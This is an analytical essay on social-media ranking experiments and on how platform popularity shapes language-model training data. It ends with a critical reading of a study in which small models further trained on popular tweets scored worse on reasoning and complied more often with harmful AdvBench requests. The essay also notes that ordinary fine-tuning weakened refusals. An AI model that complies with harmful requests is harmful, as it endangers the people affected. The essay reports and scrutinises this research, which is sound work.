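Software regularly collected recent posts from a fixed list of sources, including news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, state governors and members of Congress. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging each post would be to an average Democrat and, separately, to an average Republican. The lower rating was the post's bridging score, and posts that scored at least 3 qualified. When a participant opened a feed, a classifier identified posts about politics or social issues, and the software replaced them with qualifying posts. If qualifying posts then made up less than 15% of the feed, the software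 added more.

Using the lower rating makes this a bridging method, because one party's enthusiasm can't make up for the other's dislike, whereas in an engagement formula it can. Suppose the angry post about the hospital would get a 5 from one party and a 1 from the other, while a post explaining how the county could keep the emergency room open would get a 3 from both. Both posts average 3, but their bridging scores are 1 and 3, so only the explanation qualifies.

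A bridging ranker can also bury a true accusation that one side doesn't want to hear, because it can't distinguish it from slander. If the politicians really did laugh as they voted to close the hospital, their supporters might still rate the woman's post 1, and Tom would not learn about it from her post.

Diverse Approval did not significantly reduce polarisation, and it cut time on X by about 17%. These results are discouraging, but the study was not a strong test of the idea. It relied on a language model's guesses about what Democrats and Republicans would think of the posts, rather than their actual approval, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses. All participants also received replacement posts from the same pool, whatever their interests, which may be why they spent less time on X.

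The two Uprank Bridging rankings use the word differently. They look for language that tends to help people get along, and don't ask who would approve of it. Google's Perspective software scores each post for various qualities, and the version that also demotes toxic posts combines them like this:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here seems to cover moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation. With invented scores of 0.2 for bridging, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity, the hospital post's total is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.05 = −0.25. A post thanking the nurses, with scores of 0.6, 0 and 0, gets a total of 0.6. A toxicity filter alone might miss the hospital post, but this formula ranks it lower because of its outrage. In the experiment, posts moved an average of 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

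### Ranking by the values a user chooses

Both kinds of bridging ranking apply their designers' idea of a good post to everyone. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead let users decide what makes a post good, using the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used to study mismatched feeds on X.

A user sets a slider for each value, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The software multiplies each rating by the user's slider setting for that value, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. Tied posts stay in X's order.

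Suppose Tom sets "caring" to 1, "power" to −1 and everything else to 0. If the post thanking the nurses gets a 6 for caring, it scores 6. If a post gloating that his party has crushed its opponents gets a 5 for power, it scores −5. The hospital post might get a 2 for caring, because its author cares about her town, and so rank above a football result that scores 0. Raising the weight on "tolerance" would not lower the hospital post's score. Ratings start at 0, so a post that attacks tolerance gets the same tolerance rating as one that has nothing to do with it. The method can therefore promote tolerant posts but can't directly demote intolerant ones.

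In one test, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one sorted by a value they held strongly. They picked out the sorted one 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In another test, 250 people used the sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed several recognised it 62% of the time.

When people could use all 19 sliders, the order of the resulting feed had almost no correlation with X's order. The researchers take this as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. The result shows that the two feeds were very different, but a random shuffle would also have been uncorrelated with X's order. The researchers did not measure whether users' attitudes changed or whether users would have kept using the new feed, which would be better evidence that it suited them.

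Such feeds could become echo chambers. People's values tend to differ with their politics, so someone who turns up "tradition" and turns down "equality" may end up removing most of the other party's posts without meaning to. The simulated Twitter feed based on stated preferences also became calmer mainly by dropping posts from the other side. Engagement ranking can have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones. Some of that increase probably comes from posts that people want to argue with, so it is not obviously worth preserving.

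Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one user can push a value above or below its usual prevalence, so that nobody can silence a competing value completely. They also suggest adding some bridging posts that express other values but have broad appeal. Neither idea has been through a trial, and the limits would reduce the control the sliders were meant to give users.

### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

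Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed replaces the whole ranking, so a fall in hostility comes with other changes that may offset it. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile political posts, and people's feelings about the other party shifted. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also pushed hostile posts down and had a significant effect. The version that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect, but the difference between the two was too small to be sure of. Add News reduced polarisation just as much without removing anything, so although demoting hostile posts may work, other changes evidently can too.

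The effect also depends on whether people start with the ranking on or off. A person who leaves a ranked feed still follows the accounts they found through it, which may be why turning the ranking off changed so little on both X and Facebook. Turning it on shifted average opinion on X partly because that ranking favoured one side. A ranking that promoted angry posts from both parties could push their supporters in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

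The remaining apparent conflict is over affective polarisation, which Gauthier and colleagues found unchanged and Stray and colleagues found slightly reduced, but the two results are compatible. Calculated from the published p-value, the margin of error for people who turned X's ranking on is roughly 0.035 standard deviations either way, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the measure on X also included which party people identified with. Feelings about parties also tend to change slowly, whereas opinions about a current war or criminal case are easier to shift in seven weeks.

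A platform that changed its ranking for everyone might see larger effects. Stray and colleagues could alter what people saw on desktop computers, where they spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined, but not on phones. The experiment also couldn't change what politicians and influencers wrote, since their audiences elsewhere still had the old rankings. The researchers expect that creators would become more constructive if a platform rewarded it. Polish parties' reaction to Facebook's change in 2018 makes that plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever scores well with the classifiers.

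People's writing affects language models more than their feelings about the other party do. Stray and colleagues recorded 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the six months, and plan to report the toxicity of this text in a companion study.

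## How platform popularity enters training data

Ranking can affect a training set even though a company that copies a platform's posts doesn't copy its feeds, and so has no record that the hospital post appeared third on Tom's screen. Ranking, and the popularity it helps create, can change what people write, what other websites copy, which texts a developer keeps, and which texts it treats as good answers.

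### Writing, copying, filtering and labelling

People who see hostile posts do well may write more of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Hiding toxic posts made people's own posts less toxic, but eight weeks of engagement ranking on Bluesky did not significantly change what people posted. Ranking can also add hostile text even when nobody's habits change. Tom wrote his furious reply because the feed showed him the hospital post. With a chronological feed, he might have missed the post, and the platform's archive would contain one fewer angry reply.

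People also copy posts to other sites. A news site quotes the hospital post in an article about the closure, and people paste it into forums. A developer who collects nothing from the platform can still pick up the post from these pages, perhaps many times.

A developer can filter training data by popularity, keeping a text only if it, or a link to it, received enough votes, likes or shares. Developers can also train a model using votes as labels for which answers people prefer, which matters mostly in the later stages of training.

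A developer can keep popularity out of the selection by taking a random 1% of everything people posted and counting each post once. But if ranking led people to write more hostile posts and replies, the sample will contain them in about the same proportion as the full archive. To remove that effect, the developer would need posts from a version of the platform that never ranked by engagement, which doesn't exist.

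### How much a filter can change the mix

Suppose a developer has 10,000 posts, of which 500 are hostile. A popularity filter keeps 10% of the other posts and 30% of the hostile ones. That leaves 950 other posts and 150 hostile ones, so the hostile share has risen from 5% to 13.6%. These inputs are invented, but the same calculation works for any filter:

hostile share after filtering = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)

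Here p is the hostile share before filtering, and r is how many times as likely a hostile post is to pass the filter as a non-hostile one. In the example, p is 0.05 and r is 3. Keeping 1% of non-hostile posts and 3% of hostile ones would give the same result as keeping 10% and 30%.

| r, with p at 5% | Hostile share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 13.6% |

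If the people voting dislike hostility, r can fall below 1, and the popularity filter then reduces the hostile share of the training set.

A lenient filter can't raise the share of hostile posts by much. If it keeps 80% of ordinary posts, it can keep at most 100% of hostile ones, so hostile posts can be at most 1.25 times as likely to pass (r ≤ 1.25). A strict filter can have a much larger r, but doesn't always. When Brady, Doyle and colleagues examined a week of Bluesky posts, toxic posts made up 2.9% of posts on the platform and 4.3% of the 250 most-liked. That gives an r of about 1.5, even though keeping only 250 posts from a whole week is extremely strict. The figures come from one week on one platform and from a toxicity classifier, so r for out-group animosity could be quite different.

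The value of r also depends on what the filter counts. A filter based on replies would count Tom's angry reply in the hospital post's favour, while one based on likes would ignore it. Reddit's score for a post is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so a downvote from Tom there would have cancelled an upvote from somebody who agreed with the woman. A filter based on Reddit scores should therefore favour hostile posts less than one based on replies, except in forums where nearly everybody is on the same side.

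The formula also applies to copying. If other websites reproduce hostile posts three times as often as other posts, and a developer collects every copy, r is 3. Hostile posts are again 5% of the original posts but 13.6% of the copies.

### The Reddit threshold behind GPT-2

The best-known popularity filter dates from 2019, when OpenAI built a dataset called WebText to train its language model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they wanted a large and varied collection of web pages, but Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained too much unintelligible text. Paying people to sort through it would have been too expensive. Instead, they collected every outside page linked in a Reddit post with at least 3 "karma", a score based on users' votes. This gave them 45 million links, which they reduced to slightly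 over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, by removing duplicates and cleaning up the text.

*WebText Background*, from the open successor dataset OpenWebText2, calls Reddit's voting a form of decentralised curation and the key innovation behind WebText. Radford and colleagues treated a threshold of 3 karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". But people also upvote links that make them furious at somebody else, and the threshold did not filter those out.

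But WebText is weaker evidence about hostile posts than it may seem. Reddit votes selected the pages that users linked to, and the dataset left out the users' own comments. The hospital post could have entered only if somebody had linked to it, and a newspaper's report of the closure would have been more likely to get in. The threshold was also low, at a score of 3. Reddit starts each post with its author's own vote, so two more upvotes were enough. Each page that passed counted once, however high its link had scored.

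WebText contains no links from after December 2017, and Reddit didn't switch to ranking by predicted engagement until 2021. When WebText was compiled, Reddit ordered posts largely by votes and age, so early votes brought a link more viewers and therefore more votes. WebText is evidence that a platform's popularity scores shaped a training set, but not of what engagement-based ranking on Reddit would have added.

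### From counting votes to imitating them

Developers soon needed more than eight million pages, but Reddit users had never voted on most of the web. To select more pages, developers trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method, in which a developer trains the classifier to distinguish a reference collection of text considered good from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier then scores every page on the web by how closely it resembles the reference collection.

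For several important models, the collection used to train the quality filter included pages that Reddit users had voted for. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how such filters affect different kinds of website, lists GPT-3 as an example. Its filter used Wikipedia, books and WebText itself. The filter for the Pile, a widely used open training set, used only a public imitation of WebText. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes a mixture similar to GPT-3's for Google's PaLM. Votes on Reddit thus influenced the selection of pages that had never been posted there. It is hard to tell how this affected the share of hostile text, because a classifier learns any difference between the two collections it is trained on, including subject, vocabulary and layout.

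*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training sets, tested different reference collections against one another. It compared models with 7 billion weights, each trained on the tenth of the web pages that its classifier rated highest. The scores combine a range of standard tests, and higher is better.

| Reference collection | Test score |
|---|---|
| Popular Reddit explanations and OpenHermes 2.5 | 41.0 |
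| An approximation of GPT-3's mixture | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 |

The winning collection also depended on Reddit votes. It combined high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a forum where people ask for simple explanations, with OpenHermes 2.5, a set of artificial instructions and answers. The test doesn't show how much each source contributed, but it suggests that votes for a clear explanation are more useful than votes for a link.

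A separate test in the same project selected training pages by popularity alone. It used PageRank, which rates a web page by the links it receives from other pages, with links from well-linked pages counting for more. Smaller models trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 for models trained without that selection. The test showed no sign of a benefit, though the lower score may be partly due to chance because the researchers could not explore how much scores varied between training runs.

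*GneissWeb* (2025) reused the ELI5 classifier, *Olmo 3* (2025) trained a new version with real and artificial chatbot conversations added, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes it among current methods. According to this last paper, the reference collection is mostly instructions and question-and-answer text rather than the prose of books or encyclopedias.

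Given that emphasis, the classifier would probably score the hospital post badly, because the post explains nothing. A courteous essay on why the other party's voters are unfit to vote is laid out like an explanation and might score well. A classifier of this kind may therefore remove a lot of ranting but much less out-group animosity. This is an inference from the training examples, and a classifier can behave in ways its builders don't expect. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the texts that a classifier trained this way scored highest and lowest, and found several patterns its researchers had not expected.

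### Forums where votes find useful text

On some forums, a high score is a good sign that text is worth training a model on. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, has used Reddit votes more than once to help choose training text.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) paired each Reddit post with its highest-scoring direct reply. It then searched these pairs using queries based on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, kept 151 forums where the searches often found relevant material, and used GPT-4o mini to turn the pairs into exam questions. A model trained further on equal parts web pages and these questions scored 66% on MMLU, compared with 62% when the original pairs replaced the questions.

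*Olmo 3* used a similar set of Reddit posts, rewritten as questions, for 5.9% of its midtraining mix, a smaller collection of higher-quality text that a model learns from after the main pre-training stage. In a trial, adding these questions to web pages raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on a mathematics test from 6.1 to 4.5.

Neither trial compared high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones from the same forums, so the gain may come more from the choice of forums or the rewriting than from the votes. The question formats also imitated MMLU, which probably helped the models on that exam. The rewriting may have the largest effect on how much hostility reaches the model, because it turns a correct but contemptuous answer about photosynthesis into an ordinary exam question without the contempt.

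The institute's earlier dataset, *Dolma* (2024), kept Reddit users' own words. Its 378 million posts and comments from 2005 to 2023 supplied 80 billion of its three trillion tokens, or less than 3%. The researchers dropped comments with a score below 3 because, they said, low scores are more common for comments deep in a conversation and for content likely to lead to emotionally charged exchanges.

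If the second reason is right, r was below 1 and the vote filter made the Reddit text calmer. Rathje and colleagues found the opposite for sharing, where posts about the other political side spread further. Both findings can hold because Reddit users can downvote a quarrelsome comment that annoys them, while Twitter's retweet count has no equivalent. *Dolma* took the link between votes and emotional exchanges from an earlier study and did not use it to calculate r. Anyone with the full archive could calculate r by measuring hostility in comments above and below the threshold.

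A reply's score also depends on how many people see it. Few people scroll to the twentieth reply in an argument, so that reply gets few votes whatever its merits. Long quarrels tend to happen deep in a thread, so a score-based filter may remove part of them simply because few people saw them.

For short posts, the length rule matters more than the votes. *Dolma* required at least 400 characters for a post and 500 for a comment. The hospital post is 95 characters long, so the filter would have dropped it however many upvotes it had. It would also have dropped most furious one-line replies.

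### What happens to copies and toxic text

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduces the effect of copying on training data. *Olmo 3* used it to cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, a 75% reduction. The software first removed exact copies, then near-identical pages, such as one article on several sites with different headers. Last, it looked for repeated passages within the remaining pages. If 300 websites had reprinted a rant, only one copy would remain, and it would have no more weight than a page nobody had copied.

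Quotations are harder to remove. The search for repeated passages covered only those of at least 500 bytes, and the hospital post is only 95 bytes long. If 300 journalists each quoted the post in a different article, the quotation could remain in all 300 articles. If 300 people each wrote an original argument about the post, those arguments would remain too. Deduplication therefore removes the extra copies of a popular post but keeps most of the discussion that its popularity produced.

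Some developers then deliberately repeat text. *Olmo 3* sorted web pages by classifier score within each of 24 topics, including politics, and gave higher-scoring pages more weight. In the paper's example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. Political pages are ranked only against each other, so the topic would remain even if the classifier gave political writing low scores in general, though the final mixture did shift heavily towards science and software. How often a page is repeated depends on its score, not on how many websites had copied it. But *Olmo 3* also cites research in which heavily duplicated pages tended to be slightly better than others, and a developer who used duplication as a sign of quality would again let popularity influence the training data.

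Filters for toxic text push r down directly. *Dolma*'s researchers tried two settings on web pages. The strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9% of the text and the lenient one 5.5 to 7.3%. Models generally did better on standard tests with the strict setting, but it left too little text, so the researchers chose the lenient one. (Removing toxic text has other effects on a model, and not all of them are good.)

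When two filters are applied in sequence, their r values multiply, as long as the second treats the surviving posts as it would have treated the original ones. Suppose a popularity filter has an r of 3, and a toxicity filter then lets hostile posts through half as often as others. The combined r is 1.5, so a hostile share of 5% rises to 7.3%, rather than the 13.6% it would reach with the popularity filter alone. *Dolma*'s filters for quality, toxicity and duplication overlapped very little in the web text they removed, so developers can't rely on a quality filter to remove toxic text.

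### What companies have disclosed

These details come from open projects and from older models such as GPT-3. For today's large commercial models, most of the public information is about whether a company had permission to use a platform's posts.

Reddit sells that permission to Google and OpenAI. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for allegedly copying users' posts without a licence. Mondaq's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* lists five claims, including breach of Reddit's user agreement, and reports that a federal judge sent the case back to a California state court. The judge cited 100,000 alleged visits by Anthropic's software, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. In September 2026 a San Francisco judge mostly rejected Anthropic's attempt to have the suit dismissed, according to Berg (2026) in *Anthropic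 Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*. No court has yet decided whether Anthropic is liable.

Reddit has also sued SerpApi, accusing it of scraping posts to sell to the AI company Perplexity for training. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed.

These suits could eventually produce useful evidence, but so far outsiders have learned little from them about what anyone's training data contains. A count of visits doesn't show which posts a company kept, or whether it looked at their scores. National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) mentions that the judge in the Anthropic case considered Claude's own statement that it did not know whether Reddit data scraped for training had been deleted. A chatbot's answer may support an allegation early in a lawsuit, but it is poor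 evidence of what a training set contains, because a language model has no list of the documents it was trained on.

X and Meta run social platforms and either develop AI models or have close ties to companies that do, so they don't need to license posts from a rival. X's terms of service have allowed it to train AI models on users' posts since November 2024. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the European Union. These policies establish which posts a company may use, but not how many it used or whether popular posts were more likely to be selected.

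California's AB 2013, a law meant to make training data more transparent, has since 1 January 2026 required developers of generative AI offered in the state to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. The law doesn't define "high-level" and provides no way to enforce compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's summary as short. Google and Anthropic have also published summaries, with varying amounts of detail, according to Mondaq.

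xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law instead. Sokhansanj, in a commentary on the case, explains that the company considers the required information a trade secret and objects to being compelled to speak. The dispute has since reached an appeals court, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expects an opinion later in 2026. Even if xAI loses, it would owe the public only another high-level summary.

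To calculate the hostile share of a commercial training set, an outsider would need to know how much of the text came from social media, how hostile that text was before filtering, the value of r for each filter, and how often the developer repeated the text it kept. The major commercial developers publish none of these figures for their current models, so nobody outside a company can say whether its filters raised or lowered the hostile share. The open datasets can't substitute for these figures, because a commercial developer may use different platforms and thresholds, or no popularity filter at all.

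## What happened when models were trained on popular posts

Outsiders can't inspect a company's popularity filters, but they can train one copy of a small model on popular posts and another on unpopular ones, then compare the two. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with Twitter posts in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, a title that uses the slang term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. Fortune (2025) reported that junk posts had brought out the models' "darkest traits", including psychopathy and narcissism.

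The researchers have since become more cautious. *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, the anonymous version they submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, said their experiments were meant to "causally isolate data quality". They now call the work a pilot study and limit its findings to Twitter posts and the models they tested.

### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. They wanted to find junk posts, which hold people's attention but require little effort, and they defined junk in two ways.

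Under the engagement definition, a post is junk if its likes, retweets, replies and quotes total more than 500 and it is shorter than 30 tokens. The control text consists of posts longer than 100 tokens that nobody liked, shared or answered. The hospital post is about 20 tokens long, so it would be junk if its total passed 500. If Tom's reply were the only response, the post would belong to neither group.

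The quality definition is based on a post's content, regardless of engagement. GPT-4o-mini read each post and labelled it junk if it contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about a perfect life, and high-quality if it was accurate and well reasoned. Three human annotators agreed with these labels 76% of the time.

The long, ignored posts came to only 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers cut every other set to the same size. That is tiny beside the trillions of tokens in ordinary pre-training. (The published figures also leave a puzzle. About 2.8% of the posts had more than 500 interactions, and even if all 28,000 or so had been under 30 tokens, they would have held less than 0.9 million tokens. Either the junk came from a larger pool than the stated million posts or some posts appeared more than once.)

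The researchers then took four models that their developers had already tuned to act as assistants. One was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, and the other three were Alibaba's Qwen models. Each copy went through continual pre-training, with three passes over its set of posts, and then instruction tuning on 5,000 examples of requests and answers. The instruction tuning was necessary because a model that has just been trained on tweets follows instructions badly, so a reasoning test would partly have measured how well it followed instructions.

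The junk and control copies therefore differed only in the posts they learned from. But the engagement definition varies popularity and length together, and it compares posts at the extremes. Posts longer than 100 tokens made up 1.3% of the collection.

### More junk, lower scores

Xing and colleagues also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, when junk was defined by engagement.

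| Share of junk | Science questions, with reasoning | Common-word task | Harmful-request risk | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 91.8 | 61.4 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 83.7 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 90.6 | 28.3 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 75.7 |

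The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions for schoolchildren, and the model answered them with a prompt to think step by step. The common-word task comes from RULER, a collection of long-text tests, and requires the model to pick out the most common words in a long passage. The risk score comes from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. GPT-4o rated how far the model complied, so a higher score is worse. The last two columns come from TRAIT, a personality questionnaire, and show roughly how often the model chose the answer associated with the trait.

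A response that grows with the dose is usually good evidence of a cause, and accuracy on the science questions falls a little further with each increase in junk. The other measures change less consistently. The risk score jumps between 20% and 50% junk and then stays flat. The psychopathy score is lower at 50% junk than in the control and then more than doubles. With 20% junk, the model scored almost the same as the control on every measure in the table.

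In the 20% row, the other 80% of the training data was also tweets, so the result doesn't show what happens when popular posts make up a fifth of a general collection of web pages. Developers whose training sets contain only a little social media therefore can't take reassurance from it. *Dolma*, for instance, took less than 3% of its tokens from Reddit.

### The control posts changed the model too

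The psychopathy score has attracted attention because it rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk. About half of that rise also appeared in the control copy, which was trained on long posts that nobody had liked and scored 39.7. Narcissism fell by about 12 points in the control copy, but was more than twice as high in the junk copy as in the control. Because the scores moved this far even after training on unpopular posts, they are probably sensitive to almost any further training, and a high score is weak evidence that a model has acquired a personality.

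To get a better baseline, the researchers trained two more copies on the same amount of text, one on random Twitter posts and one on C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages.

| Text used for further training | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-text tests overall | Harmful-request risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no interactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
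| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Even training on web pages raised the risk score by about 14 points. This fits earlier research, cited in the paper, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals. The web pages also hurt reasoning as much as random tweets did, but they barely changed the long-text scores.

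Random tweets did most of the damage that short, popular tweets did. Compared with the original model, they caused about three quarters as much loss on long texts, four fifths as much added risk and half as much loss in reasoning. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on an extreme sample, because a company scraping Twitter would get something close to the random set. That is fair, but popularity can't explain much of the damage from random tweets. Only about 3% of posts in the collection passed the popularity threshold, while about half were 30 tokens or shorter.

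The size of the effect also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. At ten times the usual rate, the long-text score fell to 11.6 with junk posts and 40.3 with control posts. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 87.6 and 91.9. Models trained on junk did worse than the control at all three rates, so the direction of the effect looks solid. But a commercial developer might use quite different settings, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

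### Popularity without shortness

The engagement definition combined post length and popularity, so the researchers repeated the experiment with each alone. In one pair of Llama 3 8B copies, one was trained on short posts and the other on long posts, regardless of popularity. In a second pair, one was trained on posts with more than 500 interactions and the other on posts with none, regardless of length. The table shows the change from control to junk.

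| What differed between junk and control | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-text tests overall | Harmful-request risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −17.6 | −19.5 | +11.2 |

Models trained on posts chosen only for popularity lost nearly as much accuracy on the science questions as models trained on posts chosen for being both popular and short. Popularity was only weakly related to length in the collection, so the popular posts weren't simply the short ones. The models never saw the like counts, so something in the wording of popular posts must have made the models worse at answering questions about school science. The researchers don't say what it was.

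Popularity did more harm than shortness on the science questions, but shortness did more harm on the other two tests. On the safety test, shortness raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popularity by 6.4. The abstract's general claim that popularity is a better indicator of brain rot than length therefore holds only for the science questions.

Even the difference of 6.4 may be mostly chance. The ablation (an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time) gives the combined control a risk score of 77.6, whereas the main results give it 68.0. That is why the bottom row of the table shows a rise of 11.2 when the main results imply one of 20.8. The 20% mixture scored 91.6 in an earlier version of the paper and 68.6 in the latest. Whatever their cause, both differences are larger than the supposed effect of popularity.

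A developer deciding whether to use a popularity filter is choosing between popular posts and an unfiltered sample, not between popular posts and ignored ones. The ablation and the random sample allow a rough comparison. The copy trained on popular posts of any length scored 54.1 on the science questions, well below the 66.8 for random posts. Its risk score was 71.2, lower than the 83.1 for random posts. The two risk scores come from separate parts of the study and AdvBench scores are plainly noisy, so they are weak evidence that popular posts make a model safer than random ones do. The study is also weak evidence that popularity makes models unsafe, because the number that suggests this mostly reflects how short the posts were.

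### Answers without any reasoning

When Llama 3 8B got a science question wrong, GPT-4o-mini sorted the failure into one of several types. The researchers use "thought-skipping" for failures in which the model answers with no reasoning, reasons without a plan, or lists three steps and completes only one. The model might also reason in full but get the logic or the facts wrong.

The copy trained on short, popular posts failed 501 of the 1,172 questions, and it gave no reasoning in 74.8% of those failures, or about 375. The copy trained on posts that were merely short failed 402, with no reasoning in 29.8%, or about 120. Factual errors caused fewer of the first copy's failures, about 59 compared with 134 for the second, presumably because a model that writes only "The answer is B" states no supporting facts that could be wrong.

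The comparison suggests that short posts only partly explain the skipped reasoning, since both copies of the model learned from posts under 30 tokens and one skipped its reasoning far more than the other. Popular posts may assert more and explain less. Someone with half a million followers can write "Unbelievable." and get 10,000 likes, whereas an unknown person has to say what happened. This is speculation, but it would fit the finding that popularity affected reasoning in particular.

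When the model was told to think step by step, its scores fell from 72.1 in the control to 57.2 with junk. Without that instruction, scores on the same questions fell only from 46.2 to 41.6. Most of the larger drop therefore seems to come from the model failing to use step-by-step reasoning, which had been helping it, rather than from lost knowledge.

### Incomplete recovery

If the junk-trained model was only skipping reasoning it could still do, a reminder might fix it. The researchers had the model criticise its own answers and try again. It skipped fewer steps but made more errors overall, because its criticisms were poor. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticisms instead, six rounds brought thought-skipping back to about the original level. This doesn't show that reminders alone are enough, because a stronger model that points out factual and logical mistakes also supplies knowledge.

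Further training helped somewhat more. In the main experiment, instruction tuning had already repaired much of the damage. Llama 3 8B scored about 30 on the long-text tests right after continual pre-training on junk, and tuning on the standard 5,000 examples raised its score to about 72. The researchers increased the number of examples to 50,000, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they tried training the model on up to 1.2 million tokens of the control posts before tuning it, which worked less well.

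| | Total gap from the original model | Gap left after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long-text tests overall | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Harmful-request risk | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has deeply internalised the damage, and the table does show that reasoning was the hardest thing to restore. But the original model is a demanding standard. After the usual tuning, even the control copy fell short of it by 5.1 points on the science questions, 4.2 on long texts and 6.6 on risk. To learn how much of the remaining gap is due to junk, researchers would have to give the control copy the same 50,000 examples and compare the two.

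The repair was also modest by commercial standards. All 50,000 examples came from Alpaca, a public dataset released in 2023, and the researchers did not try a reward model. Developers tune on much more varied data, usually in several stages. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a small amount of bad text can do harm that a larger amount of ordinary tuning doesn't undo, but it doesn't show whether a commercial developer's full process would undo it.

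### Four models, and one larger one

The headline figures all come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. These are the scores of each model's control and junk copies under the engagement definition.

| Model | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-text tests overall | Harmful-request risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
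| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

Every result worsened, which is some evidence of harm. But outside Llama, reasoning scores fell by only 4 to 7 points, and two of the Qwen models still gave psychopathic answers only about 1 or 2% of the time. Fortune's summary, that junk gave models higher rates of psychopathy, is true of all four models, but the increase is alarming in only one of them.

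The paper summarises the four models' results with an effect size, Hedges' g, and calls values above 0.3 non-trivial. Hedges' g is the average difference between junk and control divided by how much the models' scores vary, then shrunk slightly because the sample is small. On the science questions, the average loss was 7.5 points and the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 25, so the effect is about 0.3 before the shrinking. Nearly all of that variation comes from including Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model that can barely do the test. Without it, the average loss would be almost the same, at 7.8 points, but the effect size would roughly double. With four models, g depends so heavily on which ones the researchers picked that each model's own results are more informative.

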